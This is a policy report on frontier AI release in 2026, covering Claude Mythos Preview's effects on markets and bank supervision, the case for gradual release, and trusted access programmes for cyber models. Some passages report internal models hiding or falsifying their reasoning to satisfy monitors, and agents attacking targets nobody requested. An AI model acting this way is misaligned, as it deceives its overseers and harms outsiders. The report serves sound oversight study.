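On 24 February, Anthropic announced plug-ins that connected Cowork to products from companies it seemed to threaten, including Docusign, FactSet and Salesforce. Software shares jumped but recovered only part of their earlier losses, according to *Claude Cowork plugins trigger a SaaS stock selloff*. This suggests investors had been reacting partly to uncertainty about Anthropic's plans, which an earlier announcement could have reduced. The remaining losses look more like investors' judgement of how AI agents would affect the business of selling software.

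Restricting access does not prevent such falls. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to selected organisations. In *A Mythos moment?*, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) compared cyber-security shares with what their usual relationship to the Nasdaq 100 would have predicted. They found that many fell sharply after the announcement, including those of CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which had access to the model. Investors react to news that a capability exists, and they get that news as soon as a limited preview is announced.

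The fall is odd, since a more dangerous world might need more security products. Aldasoro and colleagues, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, report that most commentators attribute it to fear that AI would make existing products obsolete. They also suggest a milder explanation, that companies might use AI to defend themselves and buy less from outside vendors.

### Finance authorities and Claude Mythos Preview

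Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that 99% of them were still unfixed and that Anthropic had not yet disclosed how many had been validated. The article compared the launch to GPT-2's and said both had elements of a publicity stunt, but acknowledged that the caution might be justified.

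Word of Mythos had leaked before the announcement, but most finance officials had little idea what was coming. Until just over a week before the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and World Bank, most policymakers expected to discuss the Middle East conflict, private credit and government debt, but Mythos dominated the meetings, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026).

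American authorities responded faster. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks on the day of the announcement. They could meet so quickly because many of the executives were already in Washington for another event. The speed also suggests that the officials had some notice.

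Written guidance took longer. The Singapore date below comes from a consultancy's summary, Waystone's *MAS Advisory on AI Driven Threats* (2026). The other dates come from the authorities' own documents: a joint UK statement published by the FCA, an HKMA circular (2026), and *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), a letter to bank chief executives from the head of banking supervision at the European Central Bank (ECB).

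| Date in 2026 | Days after 7 April | Authority | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April | 10 | Monetary Authority of Singapore | Advisory to all financial institutions |
| 15 May | 38 | UK Treasury, Bank of England, Financial Conduct Authority | Joint statement on steps for firms |
| 29 May | 52 | Hong Kong Monetary Authority | Circular on frontier AI and cyber risk |
| 7 July | 91 | European Central Bank | Letter asking large banks for action plans |
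| 31 October | 207 | Eurozone's large banks | Deadline for those plans |

These dates understate how soon some authorities acted. The ECB, for example, held calls with banks' risk officers in the spring, before it sent the letter. The ESRB adopted its warning on 25 June but published it on 7 July, alongside the letter. The ESRB said in *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026) that it had raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June.

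Much of the guidance repeated old advice with more urgency. The UK authorities said they did not intend to introduce new expectations, and Buch wrote that AI amplified the speed and scale of existing risks but did not create entirely new ones. A fast advisory is therefore weak evidence of a fast response. Patching is harder than issuing guidance, and banks have to do it rather than their supervisors.

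On 22 April, an industry group convened by the Bank of England said British finance was "prepared" for the risk from Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). The group was assessing its own sector, and three weeks later the authorities told firms they needed to be able to fix flaws faster, more often and at scale.

### The authorities without access

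Many European officials could not test Anthropic's Mythos model. Of the eight national cyber agencies in Europe that Politico contacted, only Germany's said it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to try the model, according to a second-hand summary, Shopifreaks' *European regulators were largely left out of Anthropic's Mythos rollout* (2026). An executive at a large bank told the Financial Times that the threat was serious if Anthropic's claims were true, but that it was "too early to know".

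Britain was in a better position because its AI Security Institute had access to the model and published its own test results on 13 April, six days after the announcement. Access sped up judging the risk, the first step in the cycle that Bernardi and colleagues describe. It did not obviously speed up the later steps, since Singapore's supervisor issued its advisory four weeks before the British authorities published theirs.

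German central bankers argued for wider access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Joachim Nagel, president of the Bundesbank, said that all relevant institutions should have access so that competition is not distorted, as Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reported. Michael Theurer, the bank's chief supervisor, argued that European banks needed the model to protect themselves, according to Reuters' *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026). European banks would benefit when software makers with access fixed widely used programs, but they could not use Mythos to look for flaws in systems they had built themselves.

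When eurozone finance ministers discussed the problem on 4 May, none of their governments had access to Mythos. The Next Web's *Europe's finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks* reported that the White House was blocking an expansion to about 70 more organisations, citing possible misuse and a lack of secure infrastructure. The Swiss regulator FINMA also doubted that wide access would solve the problem, warning that giving banks Mythos immediately could itself create a systemic risk because their security teams might be overwhelmed by the results.

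FINMA's objection deserves more weight than it got, because a bank that already takes 43 days to install a patch doesn't become safer merely by learning about a thousand more flaws. But the objection is a better reason to deny every bank immediate access than to keep the model from supervisors, who mainly needed to know how worried to be.

Institutions gained access to Mythos slowly. *Anthropic to Brief Central Banks as Mythos Triggers Financial Security Fears* (McCann, 2026) reported that by 19 May Anthropic had agreed to brief finance ministries and central banks on what Mythos had found. On 1 June, 55 days after the announcement, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cyber-security agency, ENISA, would join the programme. ENISA said it was still negotiating the terms. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*,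 one open question was how much access Anthropic would get to EU systems in return.

### What surprise cost, and what the capability would have cost anyway

The best-documented harm from the suddenness of the release is postponed bank supervision. On 26 May, AFME, the trade body for Europe's investment banks, asked the ECB in *Frontier AI* (2026) to delay inspections and security tests and to cancel a questionnaire on computer risk. It argued that these tasks needed the same specialists as the urgent repairs. Banks have an obvious interest in fewer inspections, but the ECB accepted part of the argument. It moved the questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 and agreed to consider other changes case by case. If banks had had a year to make the repairs, they might have managed the supervisory work too.

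Banks normally test a patch before installing it, in case it breaks something. The ESRB warned that a large number of critical patches could force them to choose between staying exposed while they test and cutting the tests, which could cause outages. The limited preview added to this pressure, because each flaw that a selected company fixes becomes an update for everyone else to install. Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, urged organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", as The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* reported in May.

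The extra work is already visible. Aldasoro and colleagues found that Firefox's monthly security fixes rose sixfold after the Mythos announcement. Across all software, newly published critical flaws rose from about 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. If each flaw stays open for 43 days on average, that increase would raise the number open at once from about 430 to about 860, even if staff work as fast as before. The doubling matters more than the totals, because Verizon's 43-day figure is a median and no organisation runs all the affected software. Aldasoro and colleagues caution that the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws have also grown.

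That workload comes from the model's capability, so a more gradual announcement would have spread it out without reducing it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 arrived within weeks and scored slightly higher than Mythos on expert-level cyber tasks, 71.4% to 68.6%. iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* reports the Australian cyber agency as saying that cheap open-weight models could find many of the same vulnerabilities as Mythos. Institutions would probably have faced this work in 2026 even if Anthropic had not announced Mythos.

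Many of the weaknesses also predated Mythos. In April, Australia's bank supervisor, APRA (2026), wrote to financial firms about common weaknesses in their handling of AI. It had reviewed a group of large firms in late 2025, before Mythos was public. Buch told banks to deal with problems that inspectors had already found, some in a 2024 stress test. Banks had not fixed these despite several years of warning, so a few more months' notice of Mythos would hardly have been enough.

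Attacks would be the most serious harm, but officials' warnings about them rest on forecasts. Neither Buch nor the ESRB gave an example of a bank that attackers had breached using Mythos. The documented damage up to July was emergency meetings, displaced agendas, delayed supervision and more patching work. The lack of an example does not show that the danger was imaginary, because the preparations were meant to prevent attacks.

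### How organisations plan for the next launch

There is little survey evidence on whether large organisations have learned to plan for releases that come every few weeks. Banks are the best-studied group, but surveys of them cover AI controls in general and don't measure how a bank responds when a supplier launches or replaces a model.

ProSight Financial Association's *ProSight's Model Risk Survey Highlights Core Principles, Challenges As Focus, Regulation Shift* (2026) reports that 44% of respondents did not monitor or test individual uses of AI, and another 31% did so only ad hoc. Most institutions kept AI systems on a separate list from their other models, and 42% of respondents said they never validated the systems on that list. The most common control was human review of the output, which can catch a bad answer but is a poor way to notice that a new model behaves differently across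 thousands of cases.

In April 2026, the month Mythos was announced, US bank regulators issued new guidance on model risk that does not cover generative AI or AI agents. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* found that fewer than 30% of banks in Europe had included such systems in their model-risk frameworks. Only 18% had specific standards for validating them, and 4% had built dedicated tools, though many more had started.

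Central Banking's *Busting Mythos*, based on conversations with about a dozen European authorities, notes that AI was already high on central banks' lists of worries before the model appeared. They had anticipated the general problem but had no procedure ready when the model appeared on a Tuesday in April. Better evidence may come from the action plans that eurozone banks had to submit to the ECB by 31 October 2026. The ECB intends to compare them for common weaknesses, but it has promised the conclusions only to the banks.

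## The case for gradual release, and the case against it

Supporters of gradual release expect institutions to cope better with several small changes than with one large one, and developers to learn from each model before building a more powerful one. Critics answer that small steps can pass unnoticed, that frequent launches speed up competition, and that a developer can keep using a model it withholds from the public. "Gradual" can refer to two conflicting policies, releasing often in small steps or releasing rarely on a schedule that everyone knows.

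### Learning from one model before building the next

Iterative deployment is the policy of releasing successive models fairly often so that society and the developer learn from each one. Sam Altman argued for it in 2023 in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI systems generally smarter than humans.) Altman argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which makes it very hard to plan for a powerful system in advance. He thought a developer should release weaker systems and correct problems while the stakes are low. Otherwise, the first real test would come when a system is already powerful enough to do great damage, and the developer would have only "one shot to get it right". Gradual change would also give people time to try the systems themselves, adapt the economy and write rules.

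Gradual release assumes that AI's abilities grow steadily, so that experience with the current system is the best preparation for the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* spelled out this assumption in 2025. If AI instead leapt from solving toy problems to changing the world, developers would learn little from today's models about the dangerous one, and could only practise being careful. OpenAI now believes in steady growth, though it concedes that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones.

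That concession matters because abilities can grow steadily while a method of control stops working suddenly. A developer's experience with spammers and fraudsters probably carries over from one model to the next, but its experience of supervising a model may not. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that people familiar with the companies' most advanced internal models said some of these models had hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it to satisfy monitors. One researcher expected many current safety methods to fail once models are clever enough to trick the people checking them. Working with less capable models, for however long, would not fully prepare a developer for models that can do this.

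OpenAI's 2025 statement also attributed the slow release of GPT-2 to the older, more cautious view. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting that history. According to The Decoder, he argued that the GPT-2 release had already been iterative. The events of 2019 support him, since OpenAI published four sizes of the model in turn and used its partners' findings when deciding on the last. The dispute matters because OpenAI's version makes caution and learning look like alternatives, when the GPT-2 release combined them.

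Altman promised in 2023 to change course if deployment began to do more harm than good, for instance by helping malicious users or accelerating an unsafe race. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander doubted that a company pushing ahead now would slow down later. He compared OpenAI to an oil company that keeps drilling while it plans to handle climate change very well at some unspecified time, and he suggested that such a company may wait for final proof of a crisis and never get it.

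Events in 2026 only partly answer this question. Mills reported that OpenAI told Axios it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mostly to improve security and alignment. So at least one leading company will accept a delay without an outside order. But the delay is modest, since six weeks is shorter than OpenAI's usual gap between main models.

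### Time for everyone else

The claim that gradual release helps society is separate from the claim that it helps developers learn. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish measures that change what AI can do, or who can use it, from measures that make society less vulnerable to a capability once people have it. Staged release restricts who can use a model, but its purpose is to give society time to adapt.

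Suppose a criminal uses a model to write personalized emails that trick a company's staff into giving up their passwords. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. It can train staff to spot such emails and limit who can open sensitive files, which is defence. It can also plant false documents on its servers so that a thief can't trust what he has stolen, which is a remedy. These measures take time to set up but don't require control over the model.

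Gradual release gains only limited time because other developers catch up. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, builds a strategy on this limited period. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls it an "adaptation buffer": the time between knowing what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and their being able to do it. In other words,

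buffer = date the capability is widely available − date people can clearly see it coming

Developers can therefore lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the capability sooner. If clear signs appear in January and cheap models have the capability the following January, the buffer is twelve months. Delaying wide release by three months and spotting the signs two months earlier would make it seventeen. Better forecasting doesn't require anyone to hold back a model. Toner's example is OpenAI's report that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. She thought the buffer for that danger had already begun and that governments should start work on vaccines, protective equipment and disease monitoring.

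Toner acknowledges that a buffer may be too short if several dangers arrive at once, or if somebody finds a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking. She is also far less hopeful that adaptation will work against AI systems that escape human control, because people have long experience with dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

Institutions may also fail to use the time that gradual release gives them. Writers for the Knight First Amendment Institute, who favour building up society's defences over restricting access, warn that policymakers who fail to invest in resilience may be forced into harsher, less effective measures. Bernardi and colleagues list three common obstacles: the relevant people don't share an understanding of the problem, their organisations lack money or skills, or countries fail to coordinate.

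Small steps can make this worse, because no single step seems to justify a response. Schools took little notice of GPT-3, though it could write essays more than two years before ChatGPT. Claude Mythos Preview looked like a large jump, and US officials met bank chiefs the same day. An abrupt release gets attention that a gradual one may not. But the banks still had to patch their software, and officials can see a similar jump across small steps if they compare each new model with the last one they reviewed properly, however many releases ago that was.

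In a paper in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger between states comes from a long period in which nobody is sure how close AGI is, which makes miscalculation more likely. This is a good argument against prolonged uncertainty but a weaker one against gradual public release, because each release lets governments test what a leading company can do.

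### Whether staging matters when each step is small

Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety researcher, doubts that staging matters much for models that customers reach only through a developer's servers. He argues that few releases advance the frontier substantially, and a small advance hardly needs staging. A developer also wouldn't need staging if it were good at finding dangerous abilities in tests, leaving a margin for what the tests miss, resisting attempts to get around its safeguards, and monitoring for misuse, though he thought no developer was yet very good at all of these. He also made a large exception to his argument, saying that staging becomes more important once models are close enough to dangerous that a smallish advance could enable a catastrophe.

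The launches of 2026 mostly support the premise. OpenAI's main releases from December 2025 to July 2026 each added 0.3 to 3.7 points on Epoch's index. Even Mythos did not stay far ahead for long, since GPT-5.5 matched it on expert-level cyber tasks within weeks.

Progress seems to have sped up, though. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports an estimate by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and had access to Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. At the trend of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a company releasing every 56 days would gain about 2 points per release. At double that rate it would gain about 4, so it would have to release twice as often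 to keep its steps the same size.

Developers may also struggle to tell whether a step is small. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. An average score across many subjects can also hide a jump in one, such as finding software flaws.

The larger change is that Stein-Perlman's exception now seems to apply in at least one field, cybersecurity. Financial supervisors consider the cyber abilities of current models a severe risk, so even a small further gain could matter. The case for staging is therefore good when a model is noticeably better at attacking software, but weak for an update as small as GPT-5.4.

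Stein-Perlman tentatively proposes that developers release particular features in stages. At first, a developer would withhold fine-tuning and powerful scaffolding, or offer them only to trusted users or to a group small enough to watch closely. Fine-tuning, in which customers train a model further on their own data, is easy to withhold because it happens on the developer's servers. Scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, is harder to withhold because customers usually write it themselves.

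### The gap between internal and public models

Altman's argument for small steps implies that holding back progress is risky because the public may later encounter it all at once. By late 2026 this was a practical problem. Citing more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' debates, Mills reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Some people in those debates wanted to deploy future frontier models only internally, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

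The public sees unreleased models mainly through what they do. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from 1859. Earlier that year, unreleased models carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but the attack shows that a model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it.

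Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, estimated the gap at Anthropic from a chart in METR's assessment. From late February to late September 2026, the company's best internal model was ahead of its best public one by an average of about 5 points on the AECI, the chart's capability index. The average is 5.4 with the period when Anthropic had withdrawn its public model Fable included. These points are not on the same scale as Epoch's. Brinton dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, so the estimate leaves out any earlier period when only a small team had access.

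The gap in capability is roughly the rate of progress multiplied by the delay before release. If models improve by 14 points a year, a three-month delay leaves the public 3.5 points behind. If the rate of progress doubles, the same delay leaves it 7 points behind.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the delay to grow too. A public release needs filters, user interfaces, legal work and training for ordinary tasks such as making slides, none of which helps a company use AI to build better AI. Companies may also fear a political reaction if each launch threatens another group of jobs. Customers are also becoming less important to them. Patel cites a leaked investor letter, quoted at more length in AdamYedidia (2026), *Dwarkesh on public model release*. It estimates that Anthropic's own use is about a third of all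 Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. If these estimates are right, the commercial pressure that has kept releases frequent is weakening at the companies furthest ahead.

Patel would require a company to offer a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Amodei's idea was a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and Patel adds that the model must be public during the wait. The rule would limit a company to about four generations a year, but not how much better each one could be. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary wait of 14 days, according to Landymore, which alone would allow up to 26 generations a year.

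Patel mainly argues that a model too dangerous for the public is too dangerous to use in building the next model. If monitors can't catch it helping someone make a bioweapon, they can't be relied on to catch it sabotaging its successor. This is convincing about monitors but less so about misuse. A company's vetted staff are less likely than strangers to want a bioweapon, so a model with weak refusals could be acceptable inside the company and unacceptable outside. AdamYedidia largely agrees with Patel but cautions that 90 days of public use without incident may not be strong evidence that a model is safe to use in building a more powerful one, because ordinary users give it very different work.

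An Anthropic spokesperson answered the employees who would keep models internal by telling Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is close to Patel's premise.

Disclosure could narrow the gap in what the public knows without giving anyone access to the model. Amodei has committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators with access like that of employees. In one of the first reports, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already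 crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders learned about that disagreement in November, nearly four months later. That is much better than hearing nothing, but it is slow for a school or a bank that needs to prepare, and reading a report can't replace trying the model.

### Competition, and who has to wait

Frequent releases may intensify the race between companies, because every launch shows rivals what is possible and gives their customers a reason to switch. In the Perry World House collection, Brundage warns that rapid development is already leading companies to cut corners.

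Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead "accelerates the field", but argues that it also lets Anthropic spread good practice. He writes that when new employees tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some safety measure, those companies become more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a leader draws its rivals into a race on capability as well as safety, which isn't worth it if even the best safety practice is inadequate. Amodei also acknowledges that a company can spread good practice from behind, though less powerfully, which weakens the case for leading. His evidence is his own experience of recruiting, so it doesn't show how much rivals' safety work improved or how much faster they built models.

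Releasing less often would not necessarily calm the race. In Qi's model of release timing, the pressure comes from the reward for going first. If customers can switch only twice a year, a company that misses a launch may be behind for six months. With monthly launches it can recover in a month, so each date matters less. Secrecy may also add pressure. Brinton thinks the delay between internal use and release "heats up the AI arms race unnecessarily", which is plausible because rivals who can't see a competitor's best model may assume it is better than it is. None of these writers measures the effect of release frequency on competition, so the claim that frequent releases make the race worse is reasonable but unproven.

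Staging release by user may be unfair, because whoever gets access first can repair systems or build products while others wait. Large organisations mostly got Mythos first, while eurozone governments waited. Altman argued in a 2023 essay that broad access spreads power and brings in more ideas. In September 2026 he again warned against concentrating AI power among a few, according to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Restrictions also block good uses. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a model without knowledge of viruses, which would be less useful to both terrorists and medical researchers.

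Toner opposes indefinitely restricting the spread of a dangerous capability. As the computing power it requires falls, authorities would have to watch ever smaller groups and eventually individuals, with controls that became more invasive and less effective. She supports short delays because they don't require that kind of surveillance. A short delay can still be unfair if the same companies and countries get access first every time.

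### Two releases a year or twelve

Suppose a developer's best model improves steadily by 12 points a year. The developer can release its best model either every month or every six months on dates it announces long in advance. An institution such as a bank needs 45 days to check each new model before its staff can use it.

| | Two releases | Twelve releases |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per release | 6 points | 1 point |
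| Adjustments a year | 2 | 12 |
| Time between releases | about 182 days | about 30 days |
| Days of checking a year | 90 | 540 |
| Time left after each check | about 137 days | none: the next model arrives 15 days before the check ends |
| Largest gap between internal and public models | 6 points | 1 point |

Monthly releases make each change smaller but keep the bank permanently behind on its checks. It could hire a second team or check only every other model. With the second option, it would adjust six times a year instead of twelve, by 2 points each time, and spend 270 days on checks.

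Which policy does less harm depends on how harm grows with the size of a step. Suppose that a release does harm through surprise equal to the square of its gain, so that a 6-point jump is 36 times as disruptive as a 1-point jump. Suppose also that every release costs a fixed amount c in retesting and retraining, whatever its size. With n releases a year,

total cost = n × (12/n)² + c × n = 144/n + cn

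Two releases impose a total burden of 72 + 2c and twelve impose 12 + 12c, where c is the fixed burden of each release. Both totals are 84 when c is 6. Twelve small releases are better than two large ones if c is lower, and worse if it is higher. An intermediate number can be better than either, since five releases total about 59 when c is 6. A software company with automatic tests may have a low c, while a school district that has to rewrite its guidance and train thousands of teachers has a high one, so they would want different policies from the same developer.

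The case for small steps depends on assuming, as the squaring does, that harm grows faster than the size of the step. If harm is proportional to the gain, twelve 1-point steps cause as much harm in total as two 6-point steps, and each extra release only adds overhead. Harm from surprise probably grows faster than the size of the step, because a large jump can overwhelm an institution's staff. Harm from the capability itself may not necessarily do so, and splitting up a release does little to reduce it.

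The two policies also give different kinds of warning, and the six-monthly schedule helps most when the developer also reports what its internal models can do. Suppose that a dangerous ability appears when the model has gained 7 points, at the end of month seven. Under monthly release, the public gets it at once, and the only preview is the previous month's slightly weaker model. Under the six-monthly schedule, the public gets it at the end of month twelve. Everyone then has five months to prepare if the developer describes the ability when it finds it. Otherwise, people know the launch date but not what the new model will be able to do.

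Requiring safeguards before release can disrupt either policy. Altman wants limits on how capable AI systems may become relative to people, with the limits rising as confidence in safety measures grows. Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents this as a starting point for shared standards, and that companies would need safeguards in place before each increase. Nobody can know years ahead when safeguards will be ready, so a developer that promises fixed release dates must be willing to miss them or to launch an older or weaker model on the day.

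OpenAI's practice in 2026 is closer to the monthly policy than to the six-monthly one. It releases a new main model every seven or eight weeks, so a bank that needs 45 days to check each one would have about a week to spare before the next, even if it used no other supplier.

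## Giving a new model to selected users first

A developer worried about misuse can give selected users access to a model before, or instead of, releasing it to the public. In a limited preview, the developer picks the users itself. In a trusted access programme, people and organisations apply, and approved applicants get capabilities that the developer withholds from everyone else. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview through a limited preview in April 2026. By October, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all ran trusted access programmes for cybersecurity.

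### How a trusted access programme works

Public frontier models usually combine trained refusals with separate filters (classifiers) that block suspicious requests and answers. Both get in the way of security staff, who often need to write an exploit (code that uses a flaw to break in) to check whether the flaw is real. A hospital's security team and a thief may type the same request. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates. Trusted access lets a developer consider who is making a request as well as what it says.

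Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, which the company introduced on 6 October:

- *Defense Access* covers work such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and confirming flaws. Individuals can apply, including bug hunters and maintainers of open-source software. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- *Red Team Access* covers exploit writing and authorised attacks on an organisation's systems to find weaknesses. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users each. The target is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.
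- *Specialized Access* covers attacks to test critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, for up to 25 users per organisation. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and sets no target.

Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work, and Red Team applicants must support this description with evidence. A company's own red team, for example, needs proof of a serious security programme, plus staff qualifications, published research or a redacted report from an earlier test. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic can look up a certificate, but must largely rely on the applicant's word about future tests.

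A vetted account would be valuable to a thief, so the programmes also set rules for logging in. Anthropic requires organisations to replace their API keys, the secret codes that give software access to the model, at least every seven days. OpenAI requires individuals in its programme, Daybreak, to register a physical security key.

The restrictions a user faces depend on the level of access the developer has approved. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example involving a published flaw in React, software for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for the flaw. With trusted access, the same model wrote one for a test environment but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version that OpenAI released in limited preview on 7 May, built a tool for attacking the live site and tried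 it on a local test system.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measures how often models comply with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. Ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them. With Daybreak Blue, the programme's lower tier, it complied with 2.0%, because Blue removes the filters but not the trained refusals. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and reserves for the higher tier, Daybreak Red, complied with 95.0%. Lower-tier approval therefore gives a red team very little of what it needs, though the test contains only high-risk requests and so doesn't measure how much Blue helps with everyday defensive work.

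Developers also watch what approved users do. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the company keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, with exceptions for some customers. OpenAI checks activity against intelligence about known attackers, according to its April 2026 action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*. Google makes participating organisations track their employees' use.

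A developer can withdraw access or reduce it. OpenAI's plan lists milder steps to take before removal, such as lowering a user's quota, asking them to log in again or moving them to a lower tier. Individuals who remove their security key can lose Daybreak access, and they must then verify their identity again and reapply. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or end access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its rules. Legitimate users can also lose access by mistake. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of a fault in its verification process, then told them to reapply but did not promise approval.

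### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and a project to use it for defence (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It said the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, including some that might release their models without precautions. It therefore gave defenders access first and said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available.

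Anthropic supported the claim with three examples of flaws that Mythos had found and maintainers had already fixed. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. Mythos also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

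Claude Mythos improved more at exploiting software flaws than at finding them, and exploiting them is the more dangerous skill. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic asked two models to exploit known flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181 working exploits. Firefox's developers had already fixed the flaws, so the experiment didn't endanger anyone.

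Anthropic's launch partners were the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the device maker Apple, the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had started using the model several weeks before the launch, when the public did not yet know it existed.

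Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million in cash: $2.5 million to two open-source security groups through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The credits were for its own product, so they probably cost Anthropic less than their face value. After using up the credits, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens.

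On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the project, adding industries such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

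### Flaws found, reported and fixed

On 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic did not give a total for the flaws the partners had fixed.

Much better figures exist for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. When one of its models flags a possible security flaw, an outside security firm tries to reproduce it and judges its severity. Anthropic then reports confirmed flaws to the maintainers. Some maintainers ask for the raw findings, which Anthropic sends without the outside check.

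The May figures come from Anthropic's update and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a mailing-list post that recorded the company's public count that day. The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026). The September row comes from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), which counts entries in a public ledger that Anthropic keeps alongside the dashboard.

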